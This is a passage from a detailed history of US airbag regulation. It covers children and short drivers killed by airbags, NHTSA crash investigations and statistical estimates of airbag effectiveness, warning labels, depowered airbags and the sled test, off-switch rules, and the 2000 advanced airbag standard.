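The older children, aged three to nine, usually died differently. The driver braked before the crash, and the unbelted child slid forward against the dashboard. The child's body blocked the bag, so pressure built up inside the housing. When the cover burst open, the bag threw the child upward, often into the windshield, and then backward, bending the neck too far. Injuries to the head and upper spine killed 17 of the 18 older children.

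Few of these crashes were severe. Investigators measure severity by how much the car's speed changes during impact. The change was 15 mph or less in 23 of the 29 crashes, including ten where it was less than 10 mph, and the largest was about 21 mph. Almost all the drivers had minor injuries or none, although many were not wearing belts either.

NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* gives a fuller count of the deaths as of November 15, 1996. Nine of the 31 children killed were infants, and 19 of the other 22 were between four and seven. Of the 22 older children, 18 wore no restraint, two had the shoulder belt behind them, and two wore both lap and shoulder belts. None of the children killed were one or two years old, perhaps because many children of that age ride in forward-facing child seats, in which NHTSA recorded no deaths.

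Nineteen drivers also died. Ten were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, and six were in their seventies. Ten of the drivers wore no seat belt, two were belted but had blacked out and slumped over the wheel, and four were wearing their belts normally.

The number of children killed by airbags rose from one in 1993 to five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 17 in the first ten and a half months of 1996. Driver deaths were not rising, although far more cars had driver airbags each year. Twelve of the 19 drivers killed were in cars from the 1990 and 1991 model years, which accounted for less than a tenth of the driver airbags produced. Those cars had been on the road longer, but carmakers had also later improved the design. Albaum mentions tethers, which are straps that limit how far the bag reaches, somewhat less powerful inflators, and a 1994 State Farm study that found fewer minor injuries in cars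 with such changes.

Published totals differ, mainly because they have different cutoff dates. NHTSA's 1996 document also gives a total of 52, although its own figures add up to 51. The later column here comes from NHTSA tables that Albaum cites.

| Killed by an airbag | To November 15, 1996 | To June 1, 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infants | 9 | 13 |
| Older children | 22 | 48 |
| Adult passengers | 1 | 4 |
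| Drivers | 19 | 40 |
| Total | 51 | 105 |

Airbag deaths peaked at 53 in 1997. By 1998, 30 of the 40 drivers killed were women, but only 12 were 5 feet 2 inches or shorter, two more than in 1996. Short women were therefore a smaller share of the victims than the first count had suggested.

### What the investigations could establish

These counts came from NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations program, which examined 80 to 85 unusual crashes a year. Doctors, police, carmakers, journalists and callers to a safety hotline alerted investigators to the crashes. A team then photographed and measured the car, looked for where people had hit the interior, interviewed those involved, read the medical records, and reconstructed the crash on a computer.

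This was strong evidence that airbags had caused the deaths. When a car barely loses speed, its passenger compartment keeps its shape and the driver walks away, little other than the airbag could have broken the neck of the child in the next seat. Mertz had found the same pattern in the General Motors cars of the 1970s.

Investigators could not use the same cases to estimate how dangerous an airbag was to a child, because they had chosen crashes in which a child had died or nearly died, and nobody called the hotline about uninjured children. Winston and Reed pointed out that nobody knew how many airbags had deployed with a child in front of them. NHTSA's representative sample of towed cars from 1988 to 1994 included only six such children, none of them seriously injured. Six cases are too few to be reassuring, but they show how much the results depend on whether researchers select crashes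 because a child died.

The National Transportation Safety Board studied 120 crashes that involved a child under 11 and sent at least one person to hospital. In 13 of them, an airbag had opened in front of a child. The airbags injured nine of these children, five of them fatally, and the board believed that all nine would otherwise have had minor injuries or none. Because the sample left out every crash that put nobody in hospital, five in 13 is not the rate at which children died when an airbag opened in front of them.

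The two agencies also reached different conclusions about belt use. In at least 12 of the board's 13 cases the child was using some kind of restraint, though not always correctly, whereas most of the older children in NHTSA's count had none. Much of the difference arose because the board had deliberately picked cases to cover each type of restraint. But the agencies also interpreted the same evidence differently. In the case of a three-year-old in a booster seat who survived with severe injuries, NHTSA ran tests with a car and a dummy and concluded that the belt had been badly positioned, while the board concluded that the child had been properly belted. They therefore disagreed about whether the parents could have prevented the injuries by using the belt correctly.

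NHTSA may have undercounted the drivers killed by airbags, because it included only minor and moderate crashes, where the airbag's role is easiest to see. *Fatalities in Air Bag-Equipped Cars* (1996) reviewed 39 driver deaths and found that most had nothing to do with the airbag. But in four moderate to severe crashes that the driver could have survived, the airbag had probably contributed to the fatal injuries.

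### Comparing frontal with non-frontal deaths

Researchers used a federal database of every fatal crash in the country to find out whether airbags saved more people than they killed. The database does not record whether an airbag caused or prevented a death, so Kahane (1996), in *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags*, estimated the effect by comparing crashes in which an airbag should matter with crashes in which it should not.

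Frontal airbags should do little in side impacts, rear impacts and rollovers, so deaths in those crashes can serve as a control group. Kahane, the NHTSA statistician who had analyzed the first airbag deaths in 1976, chose vehicle models that had added a driver airbag but kept the same type of belts, and counted the drivers killed in the versions with and without the airbag.

| Driver deaths | Belts only | Belts and driver airbag |
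| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontal crashes | 3,422 | 1,691 |
| Non-frontal crashes | 1,841 | 1,121 |

The columns cannot be compared directly because there were more cars without airbags. Dividing frontal deaths by non-frontal deaths corrects for this. In cars without airbags, 1.86 drivers died in frontal crashes for each one who died in a non-frontal crash. In cars with airbags, the ratio was 1.51, 19 percent lower. Frontal crashes accounted for 65 percent of the deaths in cars without airbags, so a 19 percent cut in frontal deaths is a 12 percent cut in all deaths.

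The method assumes that airbags have no effect in non-frontal crashes, so it understates their benefit if they save a few people in side impacts and overstates it if they kill a few. It also assumes that nothing else changed the mix of crashes when a model gained airbags, but many models gained antilock brakes at the same time. Cars with antilock brakes had fewer fatal frontal crashes and more fatal rollovers and side impacts, which would look like a benefit of airbags. Kahane therefore left those models out. With a larger set of cars that included them, the estimated benefit across all crashes rose from 12 to 16 percent.

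Kahane checked the result with a second method, using cars with an airbag for the driver but not for the passenger. The driver and passenger are in the same crash at the same speed, so the passenger serves as the control. Drivers in these cars died 10 percent less often, relative to their passengers, than drivers of the same models without airbags. This comparison requires no assumption about non-frontal crashes, but it could use only about a third of the data. Kahane averaged the two results to get 11 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 7 to 15 percent.

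The IIHS had published a higher figure in 1991, 19 percent fewer driver deaths in all crashes, and lowered it to 16 percent in 1993 as more data came in. All these studies found that driver airbags saved lives on balance.

Airbags cut driver deaths by about 30 percent in crashes that hit the front squarely, but Kahane found no significant effect in crashes that hit it at an angle. For drivers aged 70 or older, the best estimate was a 1.5 percent reduction in deaths, with a range from a 12 percent increase to a 15 percent reduction. Kahane warned that an average near zero might mean that airbags were saving some older drivers and killing about as many others.

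The estimates for women were slightly lower than those for men, 9.5 percent against 13.5 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. Women over 70 did no worse than men of that age. Kahane could not use the database to sort drivers by how close they sat to the wheel, so the average for all women could have masked a danger to short women.

### The first estimates for children

In September 1996 the IIHS published the first evaluation of passenger airbags, using the comparison of frontal and non-frontal crashes. According to Albaum, the IIHS found that cars with passenger airbags had 18 percent fewer passenger deaths in frontal crashes and 11 percent fewer in all crashes. It also found that deaths of children under ten in frontal crashes were 33 percent higher than expected.

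NHTSA released Kahane's report the next month. Kahane put the fall in deaths among passengers aged 13 and over at 13.5 percent, and wrote that the data were insufficient to put a specific number on the effect for children. Albaum misreports the 13.5 percent as NHTSA's estimate of the increase in the risk of death for children under 13, and writes that NHTSA left this figure out of its press release.

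By early 1996 the database contained 38 children under 13 who had died in the front seats of cars with two airbags, and 30 drivers who had died with such a child beside them. In cars with only a driver airbag, 74 children and 110 drivers had died. The ratio of child to driver deaths was therefore 1.27 with a passenger airbag and 0.67 without one, which implies that the airbag raised the risk to children by a statistically significant 88 percent. In head-on crashes with another vehicle, where a driver is most likely to brake first, the increase was 236 percent.

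But the second group was small, and Kahane suspected that chance had affected it. He preferred to compare cars with two airbags to the much larger number with none, in which 1,046 children and 1,184 drivers had died. To estimate how many of those drivers would have died with an airbag, he reduced their number by 11 percent, to 1,054. The ratio of child deaths to driver deaths then became 0.99, and the estimated increase in risk fell to 28 percent, which was not statistically significant. Kahane's approximate method for drivers gives a 90 percent range from a 24 percent fall to an 80 percent rise.

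Nobody could have been sure from these numbers alone that passenger airbags were killing more children than they saved, but the investigated cases support the higher risk. A 28 percent increase would mean that about 8 of the 38 children died because the car had a passenger airbag, and an 88 percent increase would mean about 18. These are net figures, after subtracting any children whom airbags saved. NHTSA's investigators had attributed 14 child deaths to airbags by the end of 1995. They could not count the children whom airbags had saved, and the cause of a death could not be identified from the statistics, but the two methods give numbers of about the same size.

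Kahane also found that deaths among children up to ten were clearly higher than expected in cars with passenger airbags. The increase was smaller when he added 11- to 13-year-olds, and when he included everyone up to 15, the airbag showed a small benefit. This fits the physical explanation, because by about 13 many children are as tall as a small woman and can brace their feet when the car brakes.

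### How the average hides the children

In November 1996, NHTSA's head, Ricardo Martinez, told the public that airbags were "working well" overall and had cut driver deaths by 11 percent, but warned that too many children were at risk (The Auto Channel, 1996). Both claims were correct, and a hypothetical example shows how both could be true.

Suppose that 1,000 front-seat passengers, 950 adults and 50 children, would die in frontal crashes without passenger airbags. We can apply the IIHS percentages to these numbers, treating the 18 percent reduction as if it were for adults alone.

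| Illustration | Deaths without airbags | Change | Deaths with airbags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 950 | −18% | 779 |
| Children | 50 | +33% | 66.5 |
| All passengers | 1,000 | −15% | 845.5 |

Total deaths fall by about 15 percent even though the risk to children rises by a third. Children's deaths would have to more than quadruple, from 50 to 221, to cancel out the 171 adult lives saved.

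The share of children in this example is realistic. In the cars with two airbags that Kahane studied, children made up 38 of the 759 passenger deaths, or 5 percent. He estimated that airbags reduced deaths among passengers of all ages by 12 percent, and wrote that the good results for adults and teenagers "statistically eclipse" the harm to children.

NHTSA also estimated how many people airbags would save and kill each year if every car and light truck had the airbags of 1996 and children kept sitting where they did. Passenger airbags would save 714 people aged 13 and over and kill 128 children, 38 of them infants in rear-facing seats. They would kill one child for every five or six older passengers they saved. Driver airbags would save another 2,302 people. A single net figure of about 2,900 lives saved a year would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a parent decide where to seat a child.

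### The 1984 forecast against the record

When Dole wrote her rule in 1984, NHTSA expected an airbag to cut an unbelted occupant's risk of death by 20 to 40 percent. Kahane measured a 13 percent reduction for unbelted drivers, with a range of 6 to 19 percent, so even the top of his range was below the forecast. One reason is that airbags did little in angled crashes. They cut unbelted drivers' deaths by 34 percent in crashes that hit the front of the car squarely, but many fatal crashes are of other kinds.

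The forecast was about right for people who wore belts. The midpoints of the 1984 estimates implied that adding an airbag to a belt would cut the remaining risk by about 9 percent, and Kahane measured a 9 percent reduction.

The measured figures for belted and unbelted drivers are less certain than the overall 11 percent, because police often have to ask survivors whether they were buckled up. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1996) explains that people who are unhurt in a crash tend to claim they wore a belt when they did not, which makes belts look more effective than they are. Kahane partly avoided the problem by also using the frontal and non-frontal comparison, which counts only drivers who died, so it does not depend on what survivors told the police.

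The forecast of lives saved was also too high. In 1984 NHTSA expected airbags in every car to save roughly 3,800 to 9,100 people a year. The 1996 estimate was about 3,000 drivers and older passengers a year, before subtracting the children killed by airbags. Between those years, belt use had risen from 14 percent to 68 percent, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

Leonard Evans, the airbag critic, made a harsher comparison on Science Serving Society. Deaths of drivers and front passengers stayed about level from 1994 to 2002, while the share of drivers with airbags rose from 13 to 60 percent. Evans thought this was enough to reject a forecast, apparently from the 1977 rule, that airbags would prevent 12,100 deaths. He was probably right, because such a large effect should have shown up in the national total. His argument is much weaker against NHTSA's 1996 estimate that airbags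 would save 3,000 lives a year in a fully equipped fleet. At that rate, the spread of airbags over those eight years would have reduced annual deaths by only about 1,400, and an increase in driving could easily have hidden that.

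## Warnings, weaker airbags and off switches, 1991 to 1998

NHTSA began warning parents in December 1991, about two years before passenger airbags became common. Its tests had shown that an airbag could seriously injure a baby in a rear-facing seat, so it issued an advisory against putting these seats in front of one. A 1993 rule then made carmakers print the warning on sun visors, and a 1994 rule required a similar one on infant seats, according to NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit Air Bag On-Off Switches and Air Bag Deactivations* (2024), a proposed rule that includes a history of these efforts.

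These warnings focused on infants. In 1992 the carmakers' trade association petitioned NHTSA for a broader label warning that an airbag could seriously injure or kill someone close to the steering wheel. According to Albaum, the IIHS opposed the petition because sitting close to the wheel is dangerous in any crash and because the carmakers had not shown that anyone needed the warning. The petition was right about the danger. By NHTSA's later count, airbags had killed 29 drivers by the end of 1996.

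NHTSA widened its advice on October 27, 1995, when its head, Ricardo Martinez, told parents that children under 12 should ride in the back whenever possible. He said a child who had to ride in front should wear a belt, with the seat moved all the way back. By the end of that year, airbags had killed 14 children.

### What parents knew and what they did

Three-quarters of the people in an IIHS survey, which covered 500 homes across the country and came out in February 1996, understood that an airbag was dangerous to a baby in a rear-facing seat. Of the parents, 23 percent had driven with an infant seat in the front. The survey does not show how many knowingly took the risk, because some may have had cars without passenger airbags or may have done it before they heard the warning.

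People knew less about what to do for older children. In a June 1996 poll for the Insurance Research Council, 59 percent of respondents knew that the front seat could be dangerous for children, but only 27 percent mentioned moving children to the back seat as a way to reduce the risk.

In November 1996 NHTSA ordered more conspicuous warning labels. New vehicles needed two on the sun visors and one on the dashboard from February 1997, and rear-facing infant seats needed a stronger warning from May. NHTSA exempted vehicles with "smart" airbags, which would automatically protect children, from the new labels, hoping to encourage carmakers to develop such airbags. Carmakers also sent copies of the labels to nearly everyone who already owned a vehicle with a passenger airbag.

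The following June NHTSA held nine focus groups with parents, short adults and older adults. NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) reported that many participants still thought the advice about the back seat applied only to infants. Some believed that an airbag stayed inflated after a crash and could smother them. Three of the groups compared a short leaflet with a long brochure and unanimously preferred the brochure because they wanted to know why the advice made sense.

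Other parents put children in the front for reasons that a warning label could not address. In August 1997 the IIHS asked 137 owners of cars with two airbags why they carried children there. About 20 percent said they had to, for example because the back seat was full. More than half of the rest said that the child or the driver preferred it.

The warnings probably saved lives, but it is hard to say how many. Between November 1996 and June 1998, the number of infants known to have been killed by airbags rose from 9 to 13, while the number of older children rose from 22 to 48. Parents had been warned about infant seats for much longer, so the pattern is consistent with warnings that worked slowly, but the evidence is weak because NHTSA did not know how many children of each age still rode in front. In 2024 NHTSA thought it likely that labels, publicity and child seat laws explained much of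 the later fall in children's deaths by persuading parents to put children in the back seat.

### The Airbag Safety Campaign

Most of the older children killed by airbags had not been wearing belts, so getting more people to buckle up was the other obvious remedy. In May 1996 carmakers, airbag suppliers, insurers and safety groups joined the federal government in the Airbag Safety Campaign and pledged $10 million. The campaign taught people how to use belts and child seats, pressed for stricter enforcement, and lobbied states for "primary" belt laws, which allow police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Only 11 states had such laws. In 37 others, police could write a ticket for an unfastened belt only if they had stopped the driver for something else.

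NHTSA had good evidence that this difference mattered. It estimated that a primary law raised belt use by at least 15 percentage points, and use had risen by 13 points in California and 17 in Louisiana after those states switched to primary laws. If national belt use rose from 68 to 80 percent, belts would save another 2,900 people a year, about as many as the agency expected airbags to save once every vehicle had them.

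The president of the carmakers' association went further and called the idea of a passive restraint "an illusion we can no longer afford to pursue". That was an exaggeration, because airbags were protecting unbelted people, as William Haddon had wanted. NHTSA estimated that about 1,800 of the 2,620 people airbags had saved by November 1997 were not wearing belts. The campaign was right, though, that the children airbags killed would usually have been safe if belted in the back seat.

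### A weaker airbag and an easier test

Labels and belt laws worked only as fast as people changed their habits. Carmakers could reduce the danger in new cars more quickly by making airbags inflate with less force, but many models would have failed the unbelted barrier test if their airbags had been much weaker.

In August 1996 the American Automobile Manufacturers Association, which represented General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, asked NHTSA to replace the barrier crash with a sled test. In a sled test, technicians fix the vehicle to a platform and decelerate it without a collision, following the same deceleration curve for every model. The airbag fires at a set time, about 20 milliseconds after the deceleration begins, so the test does not check the car's own crash sensors.

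The association first proposed a curve lasting 143 milliseconds, but NHTSA tried it and found that a vehicle could pass without an airbag. The association then suggested a harsher curve of 125 milliseconds, with an average deceleration of about 11 g and a peak of 17.2 g. One vehicle still narrowly met the existing limits for the head, chest and legs without an airbag. NHTSA therefore added limits on the forces on the dummy's neck, which the vehicles it tested could not meet without an airbag.

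The agency acknowledged that the sled test was worse than the crash test it replaced. The sled test was equivalent to hitting a wall at less than 30 mph, left out crashes at an angle, and could not show whether the steering column would absorb energy or the passenger compartment would hold its shape. NHTSA chose it to save time. Engineers could run many more sled tests than crash tests in the same period, and they could use similar airbag parts across many models because every model was tested with the same curve.

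NHTSA had also considered keeping the crash test and raising the limit on chest acceleration from 60 g to 80 g. The carmakers said this would let them weaken the airbags in only 31 percent of vehicles, and none of them planned to use the option.

The rule took effect on March 19, 1997, the day NHTSA published it. Carmakers could use the sled test until September 2001, by which time the agency expected them to have better airbags. NHTSA expected carmakers to cut the force of their airbags by 20 to 35 percent on average, though the rule did not require depowered airbags or set a level of force. Ford soon announced depowered airbags for all its 1998 models, and Chrysler for all but one sports car. Most American 1998 models had them. In 1998 Congress allowed carmakers to keep using the sled test until NHTSA issued a rule on advanced airbags.

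### Children against unbelted adults

NHTSA estimated how many people weaker airbags would avoid killing and how many they would fail to save, assuming carmakers cut the force by no more than 35 percent. The estimates cover deaths over the lifetime of one model year of vehicles, which is equivalent to one year's deaths once every vehicle has airbags.

| Group | Effect of depowering |
| --- | --- |
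| Children | 47 more saved |
| Drivers out of position | Most of 25 saved |
| Adult passengers out of position | Nearly all of 7 saved |
| Belted adult passengers | 4 to 22 more saved |
| Other teenage and adult passengers | 34 to 280 fewer saved |
| Other drivers | 16 to 151 fewer saved |

These add up to between a net gain of about 50 lives and a net loss of about 350. The estimated benefit for children was also modest. NHTSA thought airbags would otherwise kill 140 children, and about two-thirds of them would still die.

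The range for adults was wide partly because nobody knew how many fatal crashes resembled the barrier test. NHTSA thought 34 percent of fatal frontal crashes closely resembled it, but allowed that the test results might apply to all of them. The carmakers put the figure at about 10 percent, without supplying data, and concluded that NHTSA had greatly overstated the losses. They also predicted that weaker airbags would save 215 to 330 small, unbelted drivers. NHTSA replied that it had looked for such deaths and could not find hundreds. It knew of 21 drivers killed by airbags since 1986.

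Supporters of depowering pointed to Australia, where General Motors sold Holden cars with less powerful airbags. If American airbags reduced deaths as well as the Holden ones seemed to reduce injuries, they might save 643 more belted people a year. But the Holden data covered few crashes and too few deaths to support this conclusion. The Holden airbags also took a harder crash to set off than American ones, and NHTSA could not separate the effect of that difference from the effect of lower power.

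NHTSA did not claim that depowering would prevent more deaths than it caused. It wrote that even if the net effect were negative, the chance to spare a significant number of children "justifies foregoing the opportunity to save some unbelted teenage and adult passengers". The agency considered it unacceptable for a safety device to kill people who would otherwise have been unhurt in a crash. A seat belt may break a rib, but it usually prevents a worse injury in the same crash. The agency added that young children cannot judge the risk or protect themselves, while adults could buckle up, as the law required in 49 states.

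Martinez was more blunt in a February 1998 interview that Albaum quotes, saying "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". He called it a tough decision, forced on the agency by a technology that worked the same way for everyone.

NHTSA's other reason was that parents might turn against airbags if they kept killing children, and many more people would then die. William Coleman had made a similar argument in 1976, when he refused to require airbags for fear of a public revolt. NHTSA did not estimate how likely a revolt was, and the polls were not especially alarming. In October 1996, 65 percent of people told Gallup that they would prefer a car with two airbags, and 18 percent wanted none. But Congress had banned the ignition interlock in 1974 because people found it annoying, and airbags that killed children gave it a much better reason to act. NHTSA was also risking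 far fewer lives than Coleman had, and some of the people it expected to save were children.

### The case for a higher threshold

Some safety groups thought NHTSA could have avoided this tradeoff. The Center for Auto Safety and the Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings, founded by parents of children killed by airbags, opposed the sled test. Along with Consumers Union, they wanted airbags not to fire in mild crashes. Typical airbags fired at about 10 mph, and a threshold of 15 mph would have prevented many of the deaths without weakening the bag in severe crashes. Mercedes-Benz already sold a passenger airbag that fired at 12 mph for an unbelted passenger and 18 mph for a belted one.

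NHTSA answered that carmakers could already do this without a new rule. They could raise the threshold, or install an inflator with two levels of force, as General Motors had done in its airbag cars of the 1970s. The barrier test restricted only depowering, so NHTSA removed that restriction. To require any of these designs, NHTSA would have had to study the effects, cost and timing for every kind of vehicle.

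This explains why depowering came first, but not why NHTSA should have expected carmakers to adopt the alternatives voluntarily. Carmakers had been free to do so since 1984, and NHTSA itself said that very few airbags had such features. The Center for Auto Safety warned that companies would be even less willing to develop better airbags after spending money on weaker ones. Several airbag suppliers and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, supported depowering only if it was temporary. The carmakers and the IIHS wanted no end date, and the IIHS doubted that adults would lose much protection.

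### Who should be able to turn an airbag off

The new rule did not change the roughly 21 million passenger airbags that carmakers had installed through the 1996 model year. Owners could not simply have a mechanic disconnect them, because federal law forbids dealers and repair shops to disable required safety equipment. NHTSA made individual exceptions by promising not to enforce the law. Between October 1996 and October 1997 it received 11,838 written requests, more than 60 percent of them about short adults.

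Since 1995 NHTSA had allowed carmakers to install a passenger airbag switch in vehicles with no back seat, or with one too small for a rear-facing infant seat. In August 1996 it proposed allowing the switch in every vehicle. Turning the airbag off protects an infant, but forgetting to turn it back on endangers the next adult passenger. NHTSA calculated that switches would do more good than harm if people misused them less than 7 percent of the time. Chrysler expected more misuse than that and opposed the change, as did Ford and General Motors. On January 6, 1997, the agency extended the existing permission to September 2000 but did not expand it to other vehicles.

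On the same day, NHTSA went further for vehicles already sold, proposing to let any owner have either airbag permanently disconnected. Owners would have to sign a form saying they had read about the consequences, but they would not have to give a reason. The agency preferred off switches in principle, but carmakers had said they could not supply them soon enough.

Nearly all of the roughly 600 members of the public who commented wanted the choice. So did the National Transportation Safety Board and the IIHS. Both thought very few people would be safer without an airbag, but they feared that refusing the choice would create irresistible pressure to repeal the airbag requirement. In an IIHS survey that January, 67 percent of drivers with airbags wanted a switch for the passenger side and 30 percent wanted one for the driver's side. Far fewer wanted a permanent disconnection, with 19 percent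 wanting it for the passenger side and 13 percent for the driver's side.

Carmakers, dealers, insurers, doctors and most safety groups wanted NHTSA to keep reviewing each request to deactivate an airbag. In March the heads of the major carmakers and of large insurance companies wrote jointly to the Secretary of Transportation to oppose deactivation on demand. Insurers and carmakers had fought over airbags for most of the previous 25 years. These insurers were also disagreeing with the IIHS, which they funded.

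Their main worry was that frightened people who were not at risk would disconnect their airbags. General Motors thought careful drivers were the most likely to do this, although they already wore belts and so had little to fear from an airbag. The IIHS's own crash tests supported the concern. In a 40 mph crash into a barrier that covered part of the car's front, measurements from a belted dummy the size of an average man indicated life-threatening head and neck injuries when the car had no airbag. Some newer belts also let out extra webbing under heavy load, on the assumption that an airbag would catch the person. Someone who later bought the car might not know that the airbag had been disconnected.

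General Motors also argued that the law did not allow airbags to be deactivated on demand. It said NHTSA could exempt only individuals, had to use its own judgment rather than the owner's, and had to show that each exemption was consistent with safety.

### The four risk groups

By the time NHTSA issued the final rule in November 1997, several carmakers had said they could supply switches within two to six months. This removed the main argument for permanent disconnection. The rule allowed only switches, except for models with no switch available, and only for people in four groups.

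| Group | NHTSA's advice |
| --- | --- |
| Infants in rear-facing seats who must ride in front | Always turn the airbag off |
| People with certain medical conditions | Turn it off if a doctor judges the airbag more dangerous than going without it |
| Children aged 1 to 12 who must ride in front | A switch may help, since even a belted child can lean forward |
| Drivers who cannot sit 10 inches from the airbag | A switch may help, but less so the closer they can get to 10 inches |

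Owners had to certify that they had read NHTSA's brochure and that they or someone who used the car belonged to one of these groups. The agency then sent a letter authorizing a dealer or repair shop to install the switch. It did not ask for proof, though it reserved the right to investigate. The switch needed a key, and a yellow light had to show when the airbag was off.

NHTSA arrived at the 10-inch distance by adding the first 2 to 3 inches from the cover, where an airbag is most dangerous, the 5 inches or so that a person may move forward while the bag fills, and a margin of another 2 to 3 inches. Most short drivers could sit this far away. The IIHS asked 13 women between 4 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 2 inches tall to try it in a dozen vehicles. Ten succeeded in every vehicle, and the other three in all but a few.

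Few people had a medical reason to disconnect an airbag. At NHTSA's request, representatives of 17 medical organizations met in July 1997 and concluded that a condition justified disconnection only if it kept someone from sitting far enough back. They advised against disconnection for people with pacemakers, asthma or eyeglasses. They also found no reason to disconnect the airbag for everyone below a certain height. Airbags had opened in front of short people an estimated 150,000 times, and 14 of those people were known to have died, fewer than one in 10,000.

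These findings support the decision to limit switches to people at risk. But the carmakers' coalition had also lobbied hard for this outcome, meeting White House budget officials in August and October. Martinez later said the coalition had made him more aware of its concerns, although by then NHTSA was no longer proposing deactivation. The agency again acknowledged that the rule might reduce the number of lives airbags saved, and again said it was protecting public acceptance of airbags.

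### Few takers

By the end of October 1999, NHTSA had authorized airbag off switches for 57,183 people or vehicles but knew of only 11,195 installations. More than 75 million vehicles had driver airbags by then, so fewer than one in a thousand had an authorization. The most common reason for a driver's switch was that the driver sat too close to the wheel, and the most common reason for a passenger's switch was that children rode in the front seat.

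Some owners who had permission could not find anyone to do the work. Dealers and repair shops feared being sued if someone died in a car whose airbag they had helped turn off. NHTSA assured them that the chance of a lawsuit was very slight and published a list of willing businesses. In July 1998 the list had 19 names for California and one for Alabama. By the following May it had 48 for California and five for Alabama.

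Cost may also have put people off. Ford had estimated that a switch would cost $124 in parts and labor, before profit, while some manufacturers told the National Transportation Safety Board that it would cost $300 to $400. Many people had also lost interest before the rule appeared. In a second IIHS survey, in August 1997, 23 percent said they would pay for a passenger switch. After interviewers told them about the benefits of airbags and easy ways to avoid the risks, the figure fell to 16 percent.

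Martinez credited the Airbag Safety Campaign with calming people. John Graham of Harvard, who had told the National Transportation Safety Board that the benefits of passenger airbags were oversold, thought the airbag had a "teflon" image that bad news did not damage. Either explanation may be partly right, but the low number of switches does not show that deactivation on demand would have been harmless, because people who were merely nervous could not honestly get a switch under the November rule. So few switches were installed that they cannot have changed the national death toll much in either direction.

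### The switch rule since 1999

NHTSA had meant to allow the switches only until advanced airbags made them unnecessary. It eventually limited the permission to vehicles built before September 1, 2012. That August, NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit On-Off Switches for Air Bags* (2012) moved the date to September 1, 2015. The agency did not extend the permission again, but it kept approving switches for newer vehicles by choosing not to enforce the law, as it had before 1998. Requests averaged 58 a year from 2015 to 2017.

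In September 2024 NHTSA proposed to remove the end date. It had concluded that a few people would always need a switch, because advanced airbags cannot detect or reduce every risk. It also proposed to narrow the groups that could get one. In vehicles with advanced airbags, children aged 1 to 12 would no longer qualify by age alone. Parents of infants who had to ride in front would qualify only if the car's airbag inflated gently for a baby instead of staying off, since NHTSA had less experience with gentle inflation. Drivers who sat too close and people with medical conditions would still qualify.

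The proposal would also create a formal process for police cars and ambulances, where an airbag can throw equipment at the people inside, and for the rare cases that require permanent deactivation. NHTSA estimated that dropping the unnecessary switches would save about $9,000 a year.

In July 2025, NHTSA asked for comments on reinstating and updating the request form, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks Input on Retro Air Bag Switch Permissions* (2025). As of August 12, 2026, the regulation in eCFR's *Make Inoperative Exemptions* still covered only vehicles built before September 2015, so a driver who sat too close to the airbag in a newer car had to rely on NHTSA's discretion.

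## Advanced airbags and the dispute over the crash test, 1998 to today

NHTSA regarded weaker airbags and off switches as stopgaps until carmakers could build an airbag that adjusted to the person in front of it. In the Transportation Equity Act for the 21st Century, a large transport law enacted in June 1998, Congress required the agency to write a rule "to improve occupant protection for occupants of different sizes, belted and unbelted". The rule also had to minimize the risk that airbags posed to infants, children and others, by means that included "advanced air bags".

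The law required all of these aims without ranking them. Three months earlier, in a joint statement that Albaum describes, carmakers, airbag suppliers and the IIHS had asked regulators to put belted people first, along with children and others who were out of position, and to improve protection for unbelted people only as far as this allowed. For six years after the law passed, regulators, carmakers and consumer groups argued about what to do where the aims conflicted.

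### The tests in the 2000 rule

NHTSA published its rule in May 2000. Like earlier versions of Standard 208, it set tests and left the design to carmakers, but it no longer relied on a dummy the size of an average man.

| Test | Dummy | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight into a rigid wall, no belt | Average man and small woman | Pass at 20 to 25 mph |
| Into a rigid wall at an angle, no belt | Average man | Pass at 20 to 25 mph |
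| Straight into a rigid wall, with belt | Average man and small woman | Pass at up to 30 mph, later 35 mph for the man |
| One side of the car's front into a barrier that crumples, with belt | Small woman | Pass at up to 25 mph |
| Driver's airbag, no crash | Small woman against the steering wheel | Airbag inflates gently |
| Passenger's airbag, no crash | Children aged 1, 3 and 6 | Airbag switches off or inflates gently |

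Carmakers had to start meeting these requirements in September 2003 and meet them in all new vehicles by September 2006. The 35 mph test applied from September 2007.

A carmaker could meet the requirement to protect a child in the front passenger seat by showing that the airbag switched off. Technicians would test this with dummies in child seats and with unrestrained child dummies sitting, kneeling, standing and lying on the passenger seat. They also had to check that the airbag stayed on for a small woman.

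Alternatively, the carmaker could leave the airbag on and show that it inflated gently. Technicians placed an unbelted child dummy against the dashboard, where braking would throw an unbelted child, and fired the airbag at the power it would use in crashes of up to 16 mph. The dummy's readings had to stay below set limits. General Motors engineers had reported tests of this kind in 1972, 28 years before NHTSA required them of every company.

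NHTSA also allowed for a system that would track people during a crash and switch the airbag off if they came too close to it. No company had one ready, so the agency only created a procedure for approving a test later. It also had no suitable dummy for children aged 7 to 12.

### The dummy of a small woman

The female dummy weighs 110 pounds and represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of adult women. Carmakers objected to crash-testing it with the seat all the way forward. A University of Michigan study had found that even women of this size generally did not drive with the seat that far forward, and carmakers warned that the requirement could lead to smaller, less protective airbags. NHTSA kept the position because some people do use it. When its technicians moved the seat back three inches, the dummy could not always reach the accelerator.

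NHTSA did not add a dummy of an average woman because it reasoned that dummies of a small woman and an average man together covered the risks to most women. A woman at the 95th percentile for weight and height weighs about 199 pounds and stands 5 feet 7 inches, while the male dummy weighs about 171 pounds and stands 5 feet 9 inches. NHTSA's argument works only if size matters much more than any other difference between men's and women's bodies. The male dummy also got a harder belted test, because NHTSA had little information on whether carmakers could protect the small woman at 35 mph. The agency expected to propose that requirement later.

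### Sensors and two-stage inflators

A two-stage inflator fires only its first stage in a mild crash and both stages in a severe one. To choose, the system needs information about the crash and the person, which NHTSA expected to come from several kinds of sensor:

- A crash severity sensor measures how quickly the vehicle loses speed.
- A belt sensor allows the airbag to fire in milder crashes for someone who is unbelted and needs it sooner.
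- A seat position sensor can limit the airbag to its first stage when the seat is far forward.
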